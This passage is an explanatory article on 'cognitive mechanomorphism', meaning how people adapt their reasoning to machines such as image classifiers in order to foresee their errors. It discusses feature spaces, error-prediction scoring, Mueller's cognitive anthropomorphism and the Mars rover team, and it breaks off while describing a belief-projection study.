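# Cognitive mechanomorphism: how people adapt their thinking to machines, and whether it helps them predict machine errors

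## Predicting what a machine will get wrong

In cognitive mechanomorphism, people adapt their own reasoning or judgement to the way a machine works. The idea comes from research on how people work with artificial intelligence, particularly on whether they can predict when a machine's answer will be wrong. Reasoning like the machine might help people foresee more of its errors, but it might also make their own answers more like the machine's, including its mistakes.

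Suppose a person is shown a photograph of a green lizard among leaves and asked to predict whether an image classifier, a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, will label it "animal" or "plant". The person sees at once that the picture shows an animal. But to predict the program's answer, they need some idea of how it gets from a picture to a label, or at least of the kinds of picture it tends to get wrong.

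### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. A small picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 of these numbers. No single number helps much in recognizing a lizard, since the same shade of green occurs in lizards, leaves and cars.

Most classifiers therefore work in two steps. First, a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable settings, turns the pixels into a much shorter list of numbers called features. Engineers train the network on many pictures rather than picking the features by hand, and the settings shift until the features are useful for telling pictures apart. Some features correspond to things people have words for, such as roundness or a stringy texture, but many do not. A simpler program then turns the features into a label, having learned from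 labelled examples which features go with which label.

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, used a machine of this kind for their study with baseball photographs. They took a network that others had trained on general pictures, removed its last ten layers, and kept the 4,096 features it then produced. A random forest, in which many small decision trees vote, turned those features into a label.

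Networks have grown since then, but the work is still divided the same way. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a network from Meta with about 6.7 billion adjustable settings, which learned from raw pixels without labels and again outputs 4,096 numbers. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), researchers left that network unchanged and trained only a small program, with about 2.1 million settings, to classify chest X-rays from the network's output.

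### Near for the machine, far for a person

A list of 4,096 numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Each picture is a point in what is called the feature space, and pictures with similar features lie close together. The labelling program in effect divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, so nearby pictures usually get the same label.

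A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two feature lists v and w:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products; the denominator removes the effect of their overall size. A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common.

Closeness in this sense often matches what a person would call similar, but the two can differ greatly. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the similarity between photographs with the similarity between their human-written captions. Two of the photographs each show a small bird on a branch. Their captions have a similarity of 0.97, measured by a language model, but the photographs have a similarity of −0.06, measured by a vision model.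 Two city scenes show the reverse. One caption describes red double-decker buses in a street and the other an old building with a spire at night. The captions have a similarity of 0.44 and the photographs 0.96. Only about 2% of the pairs in the collection had image and caption similarities more than 0.4 apart.

The lizard is a real example of this. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that one widely used type of classifier places the points for lizards close to those for some plants and fruits, because the pictures share a texture, a colour or a background. Two members of the team, Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, show a flattened map of a classifier's feature space on which a buffalo, a spider and a patch of grass sit side by side. They also give the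 example of choosing the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models select the cat because of background colour and texture.

The odd-one-out task can measure how a network's judgments of similarity differ from people's. Researchers find which two of three pictures the network represents most similarly and count the third as its "choice". In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared network choices for 20 million triplets of pictures with 4.7 million human choices. They worked out which properties best accounted for each set. The human choices depended mostly on meaning, such as whether a thing is food or a tool. Visual properties such as "round" or "green", alone or mixed with meaning, played a much larger part in the networks' choices.

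How much this matters depends on the kind of comparison. When Muttenthaler and colleagues drew the three pictures from widely different categories, the networks agreed with the majority of people in 36% to 57% of cases. Guessing would give 33%, and people agreed with one another in about 62%. When the task was to spot the picture from outside a category, image classifiers and networks trained on pictures with captions scored between 82% and 94%, roughly the level of human agreement. So a network can sort things into categories about as well as people do but still judge how those categories relate to one another differently from people. This can make its errors hard to predict, because its mostly correct labels give the impression of a familiar kind of judgement, and people may not expect it to label a lizard as a plant.

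*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in a way that fits this picture. An error is human-like if the wrong label and the right one belong to the same broad category, as when a classifier confuses two breeds of dog, and non-human if they belong to different ones. Some evidence also suggests that the arrangement of a network's feature space affects how well people can understand the network. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), networks seemed easier to understand when their features followed the broad categories of human perception, while agreement with people on fine visual detail did not have the same benefit.

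### Mental models and error boundaries

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which the person uses to predict and explain what the system does. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed the general idea in 1943, and it spread into so many fields that Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed the fields' different definitions in *On Looking into the Black Box*. Recent definitions all include prediction. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) defines mental models as knowledge structures that people use to describe, explain and predict the world. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, define them as internal simulations that people use to predict an AI system's behaviour and to make decisions. These definitions don't require a mental model to be detailed or true. For example, the belief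 that an image classifier goes by colour is a mental model, and it may be a good one for some pictures.

People who have to use a machine's answers benefit most from the part of their mental model that concerns its errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. Formally, this is a function that takes an input and the system's output and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" otherwise. It differs from the decision boundary, which in the lizard example separates the pictures the classifier labels "animal" from those it labels "plant". The error boundary separates correctly labelled pictures from incorrectly labelled ones, with animals and plants on both sides.

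Bansal and colleagues illustrate the use of this knowledge with a doctor who must decide whether to place a patient in a special and costly outpatient programme. A classifier makes a recommendation, and the doctor makes the final decision. A doctor who misjudges the error boundary may accept a wrong recommendation or override a correct one. The doctor may also know things that the classifier has no data on, such as whether the patient takes the prescribed medicine. That knowledge helps the doctor assess the patient but complicates their understanding of the classifier, because two patients who look quite different to the doctor may be identical in the data.

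Knowing a machine's overall accuracy does little to help people predict which cases it will get wrong. A small version of DINOv3 correctly labels 87.0% of ordinary photographs in one standard test, but 60.4% of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, and 50.9% of household objects in odd positions and settings. A user who knows only the first number will trust the system too much on a cartoon. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) makes the general point that a team of people and AI depends on people's ability to detect errors as well as on the system's accuracy, and adds that little research has compared different patterns of error.

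Better machines have changed the problem but not removed it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 large general-purpose models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when success meant answering four variants of a question correctly four times each. The same model may therefore get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, and then there is no sharp boundary for a person to learn. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026) uses harder visual questions, also checked to be solvable by people. The best of eight models found the right answer within three tries for 65.6% of them.

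### Scoring a person's predictions

Researchers can measure whether a person can foresee a machine's errors, but the raw percentage of correct predictions is easy to misread. Suppose a machine is right on a share a of n items, and a person predicts for each item whether the machine will be right or wrong. Let h be the number of errors the person correctly foresees, and f the number of false alarms, meaning predicted errors that do not occur.

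The machine is right on an items. On f of these the person wrongly expects an error, which leaves an − f correct predictions. Among the items that the machine gets wrong, the person is correct on h. The total is an − f + h, and dividing by n gives the person's accuracy:

accuracy = a + (h − f)/n

A person who never predicts an error has h = 0 and f = 0, and so scores a. Reaching this always-right baseline takes no understanding of the machine, and any claim that people have learned to predict a machine has to compare their scores with it.

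Glasgow and colleagues showed people sets of 20 images, of which the classifier had labelled 14 correctly. Here a is 0.70, and six errors are there to find. A few possible results:

| Errors foreseen (h) | False alarms (f) | Correct predictions out of 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 | 70% |
| 3 | 1 | 16 | 80% |
| 3 | 3 | 14 | 70% |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 55% |
| 6 | 7 | 13 | 65% |

The person in the last row foresees every single error and still does worse than someone who pays no attention. Accuracy rises above the baseline only when h exceeds f, which is to say when more than half of the person's predictions of error come true. (With two labels to choose from, as in the case of the lizard, predicting the label and predicting right or wrong come to the same thing. With more labels, naming the exact wrong label is a harder task, and the formula covers only the easier one.)

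Suppose that blurred pictures make up three of the six errors and two of the 14 correct labels. Predicting an error for every blurred picture gives h = 3 and f = 2, a gain of one correct prediction in 20 over the baseline. In general, a cue improves on the baseline only if it is more than a/(1 − a) times as common among the machine's errors as among its correct answers. For a machine that is right 70% of the time, that factor is about 2.3, and blur exceeds it at 3.5. For a machine that is right 97% of the time, the factor is about 32. Few cues that a person could pick up by watching a machine are likely to reach that level, so the baseline is harder to beat when the machine is better, and there is less to gain by beating it.

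People also fall short of such a baseline outside the laboratory. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate by message and often deceive one another. According to figures in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), players who judged whether a message was a lie were right 91.4% of the time, but they would have been right 94.9% of the time if they had trusted every message. The formula (h − f)/n gives −0.035, which means their false suspicions outnumbered the lies they caught by 35 per thousand messages.

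The players may still have had reason to suspect others, because the formula counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, and in practice they seldom are. If a missed error is c times as bad as a false alarm, predicting errors is worthwhile whenever c × h is greater than f. For the Diplomacy players, c would have to be more than six. In the game that Bansal and colleagues built for their experiments, c was four, because accepting a wrong answer lost a player 16 cents and accepting a right one earned four. A player in that game could raise three false alarms for every error caught, score well below the always-right baseline, and still earn more money than by accepting every answer.

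## What cognitive mechanomorphism means

"Cognitive mechanomorphism" is not an established term. The closest thing to it in research is a remark by Glasgow and colleagues about their baseball experiment. Some participants saw extra pictures that the classifier represented as similar, and their own labels for the photographs became somewhat less accurate. The researchers suggested that people may "mechanomorphize" themselves, which they called, in a sense, the inverse of anthropomorphism. They put the verb in quotation marks and did not define it, and no later work appears to have used the full phrase.

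The remark concerns a change that people did not intend. But these people were also trying to predict the classifier's labels, and someone doing that may reason in the machine's terms on purpose. Cognitive mechanomorphism covers both. The deliberate form, machine-perspective reasoning, is working out what a machine will do by reasoning from its inputs, features or rules. The unintended form, judgement shift, is when a person's own answer moves toward the machine's.

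In the lizard example, a person uses machine-perspective reasoning if they think, "There is a lot of leafy green here, so the program will probably label this 'plant'," while still knowing that the picture shows an animal. Their own judgement has shifted if, after an hour of such pictures, they glance at a half-hidden lizard and take it for a plant, as the program does.

Here, o is the person's own answer, p is their prediction of the machine's answer, and m is the machine's actual answer.

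- In projection, the person assumes that the machine will judge as they do, so p = o.
- In machine-perspective reasoning, the person reaches p from some idea of how the machine arrives at m. The prediction can differ from o, and o stays where it was.
- In judgement shift, o itself changes, and it matches m on more items than it would have without the machine's influence.

A fall in accuracy is therefore not enough to show judgement shift. When there are only two labels, a person who starts to mislabel a picture moves toward the machine's judgement if the machine also mislabels it, and away from it if the machine is right. Tiredness could cause both kinds of mistake, so researchers need to know which pictures people got wrong as well as how many. A shift can also improve accuracy, if the machine is right about pictures the person used to mislabel.

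Judgement shift covers changes that people did not choose to make and may not notice, so it excludes taking advice. For example, a doctor may change a diagnosis because a classifier disagrees and the doctor knows that it has a good record on such cases. The doctor's answer has moved toward the machine's, but the doctor deliberately weighed the evidence. Judgement shift and advice-taking are hard to distinguish in practice because people can't always know why they changed their minds.

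The boundary of machine-perspective reasoning is also unclear. A person who has noticed that a classifier often fails on blurred photographs can use blur to predict errors without knowing why it matters. If they then suppose that the classifier relies on fine texture, which blur removes, they are reasoning from the machine's workings. Most people probably do some of both, and their predictions alone don't show how much of each.

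### Describing people and animals as machines

Mechanomorphism, in its older sense, means describing people or animals as machines. Thomas Hobbes compared the heart to a spring and the joints to wheels, and René Descartes held that animals are machines whose behaviour physical laws can fully explain. According to *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026), R. H. Waters introduced the word much later, in 1948, to name the old habit of interpreting human behaviour through concepts and processes that belong to machines. In 1986 L. R. Caporael paired mechanomorphism, which treats humans as machine-like, with anthropomorphism, which treats machines as human-like.

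Caporael's pair resembles the contrast that Glasgow and colleagues drew, but both halves of it concern the traits that an observer attributes to something. In the baseball experiment, people changed how they labelled photographs, and a person can label photographs as a classifier does without holding any view about whether people are machines.

The liveliest debates about mechanomorphism have concerned animals. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* (Karlsson, 2012) reviews a dispute between John Kennedy and Eileen Crist. In 1992, Kennedy called anthropomorphism a disease and wanted scientists to describe animal behaviour in technical language that makes no reference to an inner life. He compared animals to heat-seeking missiles, which move as if they had a purpose because engineers built them for one, but which intend nothing. In the same way, evolution can produce behaviour that looks purposeful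 in an animal that has no conscious purpose. Crist objected in 1999 that technical language is not neutral, because it makes individual animals disappear behind a theory and gives them the features of lifeless instruments.

Karlsson separates two uses of the missile in the argument. As an analogy, it shows only that movement toward a goal does not prove a conscious intention. Kennedy then moves from this to what Karlsson calls a homology, a claim that animals and missiles are alike in nature, so that animals have no conscious intentions because missiles have none. Karlsson thinks that people can keep machine analogies and drop the homology. He hopes for a "critical mechanomorphism" that would sort useful machine terms from misleading ones, as other scholars have tried to do for human terms. One test from that earlier work is whether the terms help with prediction. If ascribing emotions to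 animals regularly goes with successful predictions of what they do, researchers have reason to continue. The same test can be applied to machine-perspective reasoning without first settling the nature of minds, because the value of such reasoning to someone who works with a classifier depends on the predictions it yields.

More recent terms mostly follow Waters and Caporael. Henrik Skaug Sætra's "robotomorphy" means projecting robots' characteristics and capabilities onto ourselves. He modeled the word on Arthur Koestler's "ratomorphy", which meant explaining human nature by findings about rats. Sætra worries that the comparison changes people's standards as well as their descriptions. If people reduce love to what a robot can supply, such as unlimited patience and devotion, the robot will seem better at love than any human.

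*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) defines several such terms. Robomorphism ascribes robot traits to people, animals or objects. Technomorphism ascribes technological characteristics to people, often to explain them. Mechanistic dehumanization likens people to objects or automata and denies them traits such as warmth and individuality. All of these terms describe attributing traits to something, not changing how one solves a problem. The paper also lists a 30-item questionnaire that measures how readily people see others as machine-like, but a high score would be little help in judging whether someone could predict a classifier's next mistake.

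### LLMorphism and the charge of bias

The newest of these concepts is LLMorphism, Capraro's term for the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. He suggests that people may arrive at this belief by reversing a familiar inference. Fluent language used to be good evidence of a human mind. Now that programs produce it too, people may conclude that humans might think like these programs. The belief could spread as people map features of the programs onto themselves by analogy and start using words such as "prompting", "hallucination" and "training data" to describe thought.

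Capraro argues that the inference is invalid because similar output can come from different processes. Human speakers have bodies, needs, relationships and responsibility for what they say, while a language model learns statistical regularities in text. He accepts that some comparisons are legitimate, since people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. In his account, the bias is treating these partial similarities as a general theory of the mind. He acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has.

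In a Hacker News discussion of *LLMorphism*, the user thepasch objected that Capraro defines the belief as biased from the start and then argues against a straw man. The objection is partly overstated, because Capraro gives reasons for rejecting the inference, but it points to a real difficulty in measuring LLMorphism. Capraro proposes a questionnaire that would cover, among other topics, the belief that human thought and speech are forms of next-word prediction. He also notes that people anticipate upcoming words and that models of next-word prediction partly match brain activity during language processing. A psychologist who had read that research might agree with several items on good grounds. Agreement would show that a person holds the belief, but researchers would need further evidence that a bad inference led to it.

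For this reason, it seems better to define cognitive mechanomorphism without assuming that the adaptation helps or harms people, and to test its effects in experiments.

### Reasoning like a machine without the belief

A person can reason from a machine's workings while rejecting every comparison between machines and people. An engineer who believes in an immaterial soul can still work out that a classifier will confuse a lizard with a leaf, because the engineer is using a model of the classifier for a limited purpose. Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* attributes the long quarrel over whether living things are machines partly to the mistaken belief that a formal model captures everything about the thing it models. Someone without that belief can limit a machine model to the cases where it works.

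Conversely, someone may be convinced that the brain is a kind of neural network and never think about how any actual network reaches its answers. That belief even gives them a reason to project their own thinking onto the model. If their mind works like a language model, then what seems obvious to them should seem obvious to the model, and they can predict its answers by consulting themselves. LLMorphism could therefore lead people away from machine-perspective reasoning. No study has tested this, but the possibility means that researchers can't use people's beliefs about human nature to measure how they reason about machines.

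Judgement shift requires even less belief. A person who has seen many examples of a classifier's behaviour could start to give answers closer to the classifier's, without having any theory about the classifier or about people.

### Some hard cases

A programmer who traces code by hand goes through it line by line and writes down the value of each variable. In some programming languages, dividing the whole number 7 by the whole number 2 gives 3, because the machine discards the remainder. The programmer writes 3, despite knowing that half of seven is 3.5. This is an unusually pure case of machine-perspective reasoning, because the rules are fully known. It involves adaptation as well as calculation, since the programmer sets aside their ordinary way of dividing to follow the machine's. A beginner who fails to do so will predict the wrong result.

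Suppose a chess-playing program, or engine, looks a fixed number of moves ahead. A player who knows this can prepare an attack that arrives one move beyond that limit. The plan depends on a difference between the player's own judgement, that the position is winning, and the player's prediction that the engine will not detect the danger. This is machine-perspective reasoning. Another player may have read that a certain opening beats this engine and repeat the moves. This player exploits the same weakness but relies on past results, without reasoning about the machine. A third may have practised against engines for years, until the moves engines tend to choose look right. If the player did not intend to learn the engines' style, this is judgement shift, and it may well have made the player stronger.

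A tired colleague might say, "My context window is full," referring to the amount of text that a language model can take into account at once. The remark describes a person in machine terms, so it is mechanomorphism in the older sense. It fits Capraro's suggestion that such words are becoming a vocabulary for thought, though it may just be a joke. Either way, the colleague has not predicted anything about a machine, and their answers to other questions have not become more like a machine's. The case would change if the colleague used the same idea to predict that a chatbot will forget an instruction from the start of a very long conversation.

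The richest case is the team that ran the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. The sociologist Janet Vertesi spent more than two years with the team and described its work in a conference paper, *Seeing like a rover* (2008), and at greater length in a journal article, *Seeing like a Rover* (2012). The team could not steer the rovers with a joystick because signals took too long to travel. Chiappe and Vervaeke explain in *Distributed Cognition and the Experience of Presence in the Mars Exploration Rover* (2021) that engineers sent a batch of commands once per Martian day, and the scientists then waited for pictures and readings to learn what had happened. They had to work out beforehand what the robot would be able to see and reach.

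They did much of this with their bodies. Vertesi watched a camera operator work out how the rover would have to move its instrument arm to photograph a particular target. The operator held her hands up to her head to stand for the rover's left and right cameras and turned at the waist. Scientists in planning meetings rolled their chairs around to try out possible drives. The team also had a standard gesture for the instrument arm. They raised the upper arm to shoulder height, let the forearm hang at a right angle with the fist toward the ground, and then moved it only as the rover's arm could move. There was a correct way to do this, and team members could recognize one another by it. The Space Review's *Seeing Like A Rover*, a review of Vertesi's 2015 book, quotes her account of people using their feet to suggest how the rovers' wheels would dig trenches.

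Vertesi called this "technomorphism", which she described as "developing a sensibility to what the rover might see, think, or feel". Phillips and de Visser use the same word for ascribing machine traits to people. Vertesi's sense is close to machine-perspective reasoning. The camera operator restricted her own movements to those the rover could make and observed the result, which did not require her to believe that she was a machine.

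These episodes are not a perfect fit, because the rover did not label or judge anything. The team was predicting the reach of an arm and the view from a camera, which people can model with their own bodies far more easily than they can model a list of 4,096 features. Some of what Vertesi saw also falls outside the definition. Team members felt the rovers' mechanical faults as aches and pains, and she noticed a stiffness in her own body that went with Spirit's stuck wheel, but these feelings changed no prediction or answer. How team members talked is also a poor guide to how they were thinking, since a scientist who says "we" may be imagining the rover's position or may just be proud of the project. Physics World's *Life among the mertians*, a review of William Clancey's study of the same mission, quotes his finding that members described events on Mars in the first person ("we did something"),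 in the second and in the third.

A change in how the scientists saw the landscape is harder to classify. They often worked with pictures from fish-eye lenses, which distort distances, and according to Chiappe and Vervaeke they developed an intuitive sense of the space in them. Rocks came to look reachable or out of reach, and paths inviting or forbidding, depending on what the rover could manage. This resembles judgement shift because it was quick and unforced, but the scientists were still making judgements about the rover. It would have been judgement shift if the rover's limits had made them misjudge what they themselves could reach at home.

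The team also humanized the rovers. Nerlich (2012), in *Seeing like the Mars Curiosity Rover*, points out that team members called the panoramic cameras "eyes" and said that the rovers slept and took naps, while they were learning to see and move as the rovers did. So anthropomorphism and cognitive mechanomorphism can occur in the same people at the same time. Calling the cameras eyes may even have made it easier for team members to imagine their own eyes in the cameras' place.

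Chiappe and Vervaeke argue that "becoming the rover" made the scientists better at spotting what they could do on Mars, and they offer a psychological explanation. But their evidence comes from ethnographers' reports, and they present their account as a framework for further testing. Vertesi observed experts relying on the method in work that mattered to them, which is a good reason to think that people can do it and find it useful. Measuring how much it improved their predictions would require comparing them with equally experienced people who planned the same manoeuvres without it.

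### The claim in six premises

The case for cognitive mechanomorphism as a help in working with machines depends on several separate claims, and it can fail at any of them:

1. Foreseeing a machine's errors improves people's work with it.
2. By default, people predict a machine by projection.
3. Projection fails where the machine and the person judge differently.
4. People can take on part of a machine's way of judging.
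5. Doing so predicts the machine's errors better than projection does.
6. The cost to people's own judgement is acceptable.

Glasgow and colleagues start from something like premise 1. They cite earlier work on "interpredictability", the idea that teammates must be able to anticipate each other. The premise holds only if people can act on what they foresee. A doctor who expects a classifier to be wrong about a patient gains little if the doctor doesn't know the right answer and has no time to run another test.

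One argument for premise 2 comes from human evolution. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a person's own mental life as an especially accessible reference point for interpreting other entities. For a highly social species, ascribing similar mental states to others was a good way to predict what they would do. This is a reason to expect people to project, but we can't infer from it how often they do so with an image classifier, or how easily they stop.

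We can make premise 3 more exact by calculating how accurate projection is. Someone who projects predicts that the machine will give their own answer, so the accuracy of their predictions is the rate at which they and the machine agree. In the sets of 20 baseball photographs, for example, the classifier labelled 14 correctly. A person who labels all 20 correctly and projects will correctly predict 14 of the classifier's answers, which matches the always-right baseline. So on tasks that people find easy, beating projection is nearly the same as beating the baseline.

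On harder tasks, projection can do better. Suppose a trainee sorts 20 X-rays into healthy and diseased and gets five wrong, a classifier gets six wrong, and four of these mistakes fall on the same X-rays. The trainee's prediction fails on the one X-ray that only the trainee got wrong and the two that only the classifier got wrong. The trainee therefore predicts 17 of the 20 answers correctly, against a baseline of 14. This score is of little use for catching the four shared mistakes, because the trainee doesn't know those answers are wrong. But a person can score well at predicting a machine because they share its weaknesses.

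One of premises 4 and 5 can be true without the other, because a person may adopt the wrong part of the machine's way of judging. Nobody can hold thousands of features in mind, so people have to use a rough substitute such as "it goes by colour". If the classifier relies on texture, careful reasoning from colour could produce worse predictions than projection. Even good predictions don't prove that the substitute is correct. Someone who thinks a classifier recognizes baseball by the grass may predict it well even if it responds to any large green area. A photograph of a player in front of a green wall would reveal the difference. The further claim that machine-perspective reasoning gives people more accurate mental models therefore needs separate evidence, such as people's explanations or their predictions for unfamiliar kinds of picture.

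Premise 6 depends partly on which form of cognitive mechanomorphism is involved. Suppose two people each correctly predict 16 of the classifier's 20 answers in the baseball task. The first labels every photograph correctly and foresees two of the six errors by reasoning about the classifier, with no false alarms. The second has come to see two of the misclassified photographs the way the classifier labels them, and projects. This person labels only 18 photographs correctly. For someone who projects, each additional mistake they share with the machine adds one correct prediction and removes one correct label. A researcher can tell the two people apart only by also asking for their own labels, as Glasgow and colleagues did.

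How much those two lost answers matter depends on the person's job and on how long the shift lasts. A person who only decides which photographs should go to a second reader might accept the loss. It is much more serious for a doctor who has the final say over a classifier's recommendation, because the doctor is there to catch the classifier's mistakes, and those are the cases where the doctor's own judgement has failed. A doctor who is back to judging patients in the usual way the next morning has lost less than one who still judges like the classifier when no classifier is involved.

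## Expecting a machine to think like a person

Cognitive anthropomorphism is the expectation that a machine's cognition works like human cognition. Mueller (2020) introduced the term in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*. He thought this expectation was common among users of image classifiers and often mistaken. Clifford Nass and his colleagues had argued earlier that people treat computers as they treat other people, and even credit them with personalities. Mueller extended this claim from social behaviour to thinking, arguing that people also assume an artificial system perceives and reasons as humans do.

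The two habits don't have to go together. Someone can thank a voice assistant and have no idea, or an accurate idea, of how it turns sound into words. So the social finding makes Mueller's claim plausible but doesn't establish it, and his other evidence is indirect. He notes that classifiers often seem strange to their users, and takes this as a sign that they expected something more human. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies that fit this reading. In both, people thought a system was less accurate when it failed at "easy" tasks than when it failed at hard ones.

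But people can also be surprised by an easy mistake because they expect a finished product to be right. Someone who trusts a pocket calculator would be astonished by a wrong sum, even if they had never thought it did arithmetic the way people do. Trusting a machine and assuming it thinks like a person usually lead to the same prediction, so premise 2, that people predict machines by projection, is harder to test than it looks.

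### Four expectations about image classifiers

Mueller compared what psychologists know about how people sort pictures into categories with the behavior of classifiers that he and his colleagues had tested, including services from Google, IBM and Amazon. His paper is a commentary and did not record people's predictions, so the wrong predictions below are inferred from the differences he described. His description of the machines is now partly out of date.

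People usually name things at a middle level of detail, which psychologists call the basic level. Most people shown a pair of needle-nose pliers, for example, say "pliers" and not "tool" or "needle-nose pliers". Many classifiers of Mueller's time could not do this for animals, because they had learned from a standard collection whose 1,000 labels included more than 100 kinds of dog but no "dog". A person who can't identify a breed says "dog" and may expect the machine to do the same, but these classifiers had to pick a breed. An answer such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever" could therefore look like expert knowledge when it was only the nearest label on the list.

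Models that answer in free text don't have this restriction. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, found that two such models prefer basic-level names, as people do. The models also reproduced the way experts' preferred level of naming shifts within their own subject. The researchers suggest that the models learned these habits from human data. A user who expects such a model to say "dog" will therefore usually be right, but the mismatch remains for programs that have to choose from a fixed list.

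People can recognize a chair from behind because they work out its three-dimensional shape, helped by assumptions such as symmetry. They may therefore expect a machine that recognizes the chair from the front to recognize it from any side. Mueller warned that classifiers that don't infer depth would have trouble doing this.

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested networks and more than 300 people on a task of this kind. Each trial showed two views of one object and one view of another, and the task was to pick the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, people scored 78.9. DINOv2, a predecessor of the DINOv3 network described earlier, scored 28.5. VGGT, another network, scored 83.0, which was not significantly different from the human score. VGGT had learned to predict where the camera stood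 and how far away things were from sets of photographs taken at different places in the same scene. The same trials also tended to be hard for VGGT and for people. People were right on 63.0% of the trials where VGGT was least confident and 92.5% of those where it was most confident.

On this task, projection would help a user predict VGGT's behavior but mislead them about DINOv2's. Yet VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, and a user who had seen the two systems handle only easy pictures could hardly guess which was which.

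Mueller's third contrast concerns blurred or partly covered pictures. Mueller reported that blur often severely impairs classifiers. People tend to see overall shape before details, so they can tell that a blurred figure is a person even if they can't tell the person's age. They also fill in what is hidden, so they see a dog behind a fence as one dog. They may therefore expect a machine to recognize a picture's subject whenever it is still obvious to them.

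Current models still make visual mistakes that people would hardly expect. One picture in *HumanSightBench* shows a head facing the viewer with the eyes looking left. Four large models, including GPT-6 Astra, each answered three times out of three that the eyes were looking at the viewer. The inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues found across variants of an easy question is just as unexpected. A person who has solved one variant would expect to solve the others too, and by projection would expect the same of the model.

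Finally, people learn fast. They can learn a new category from three to nine examples, and can recognize thousands of pictures after seeing each one once. Networks in 2020 needed many examples, and could mislabel pictures from their own training set. A user may therefore wrongly expect a classifier to learn a new category from a handful of pictures, and to be right about every picture it was trained on. Reusing a network that has already learned general features, as Glasgow and colleagues did for their baseball classifier, reduces the number of new pictures needed, so the difference between people and networks has probably shrunk but not disappeared.

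### Changing the machine, the user or what passes between them

Mueller proposes three ways to deal with the mismatch. Designers can change the AI, the human, or the interaction between the two.

One way to change the AI is to build systems that succeed and fail as people do, but Mueller is wary of this. People adopt AI because it does a job better, faster or more cheaply than a human, so he sees little point in giving it human biases or forgetfulness. He prefers changes that bring a system closer to what users expect without making it worse.

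Muttenthaler and colleagues have since tried something like this with a method called AligNet. They adjusted one network to fit human judgements of similarity, used it to generate a much larger set of such judgements, and trained other networks on that set. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI “thinks” like us*, the method is meant to supply the hierarchies of meaning that ordinary vision models generally fail to capture. If the method makes a network's labels agree with people's more often, users will predict the network better by projection, but projection won't help them notice any human mistakes the network has learned.

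Mueller recommends changing the human through training that shows both what a system can do and where it fails. He and his co-workers had already proposed an "experiential user guide" and a tutorial, both based on examples at the limits of a system's performance. A user who has learned that a classifier fails on blurred pictures can disregard how easy such a picture looks to them. Of the three remedies, this one is closest to teaching machine-perspective reasoning.

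Changing the interaction leaves the user and the system as they are, but gives the user more information about how the system reached its answer. For example, a display might mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the label. Mueller doubts that such displays are enough and wants interfaces that also let users compare cases and test their ideas about the system.

### The case for one's own eyes

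Mueller mostly treats anthropomorphism as a source of error. A year earlier, Bos, Glasgow and colleagues had presented it more favourably in *Mental models of AI-based systems* (2019). They asked people to predict the results of an image classifier and gave them feedback. Participants were right 69% of the time at the start and only 73% after 137 trials. Glasgow and colleagues later wrote that people did not learn to predict the classifier and tended to attribute to it aspects of their own visual processes.

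Bos and colleagues called this effective anthropomorphism. As Mueller summarizes it, assuming human-like cognition can be an effective way to form a first mental model of an AI system. If people used their own perception as a stand-in for the classifier's, they had a usable model before the first trial, which would explain why their scores were good at the start and then hardly improved.

How well the anthropomorphism worked depends on how often the classifier was right, though. If it was right on 60% of the pictures, a score of 73% is 13 points better than always predicting success. If it was right on 80%, people would have done better to predict success every time. The small improvement is easier to interpret. Feedback on 137 pictures gave participants many chances to learn where the classifier's judgement differed from their own, but they learned little. One reason may be that this kind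 of feedback shows that the classifier was wrong about a picture, but not which of the picture's many properties caused the error.

### Belief projection

Patrick Shafto's group at Rutgers University tested projection more directly in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021). The researchers showed 631 people 150 pictures each and asked which of two labels, one of them always correct, a "robot" would give. The robot was a version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and the researchers chose the pictures so that it was wrong on 100 and right on 50. They told participants only that the robot sometimes made mistakes, and gave no feedback.

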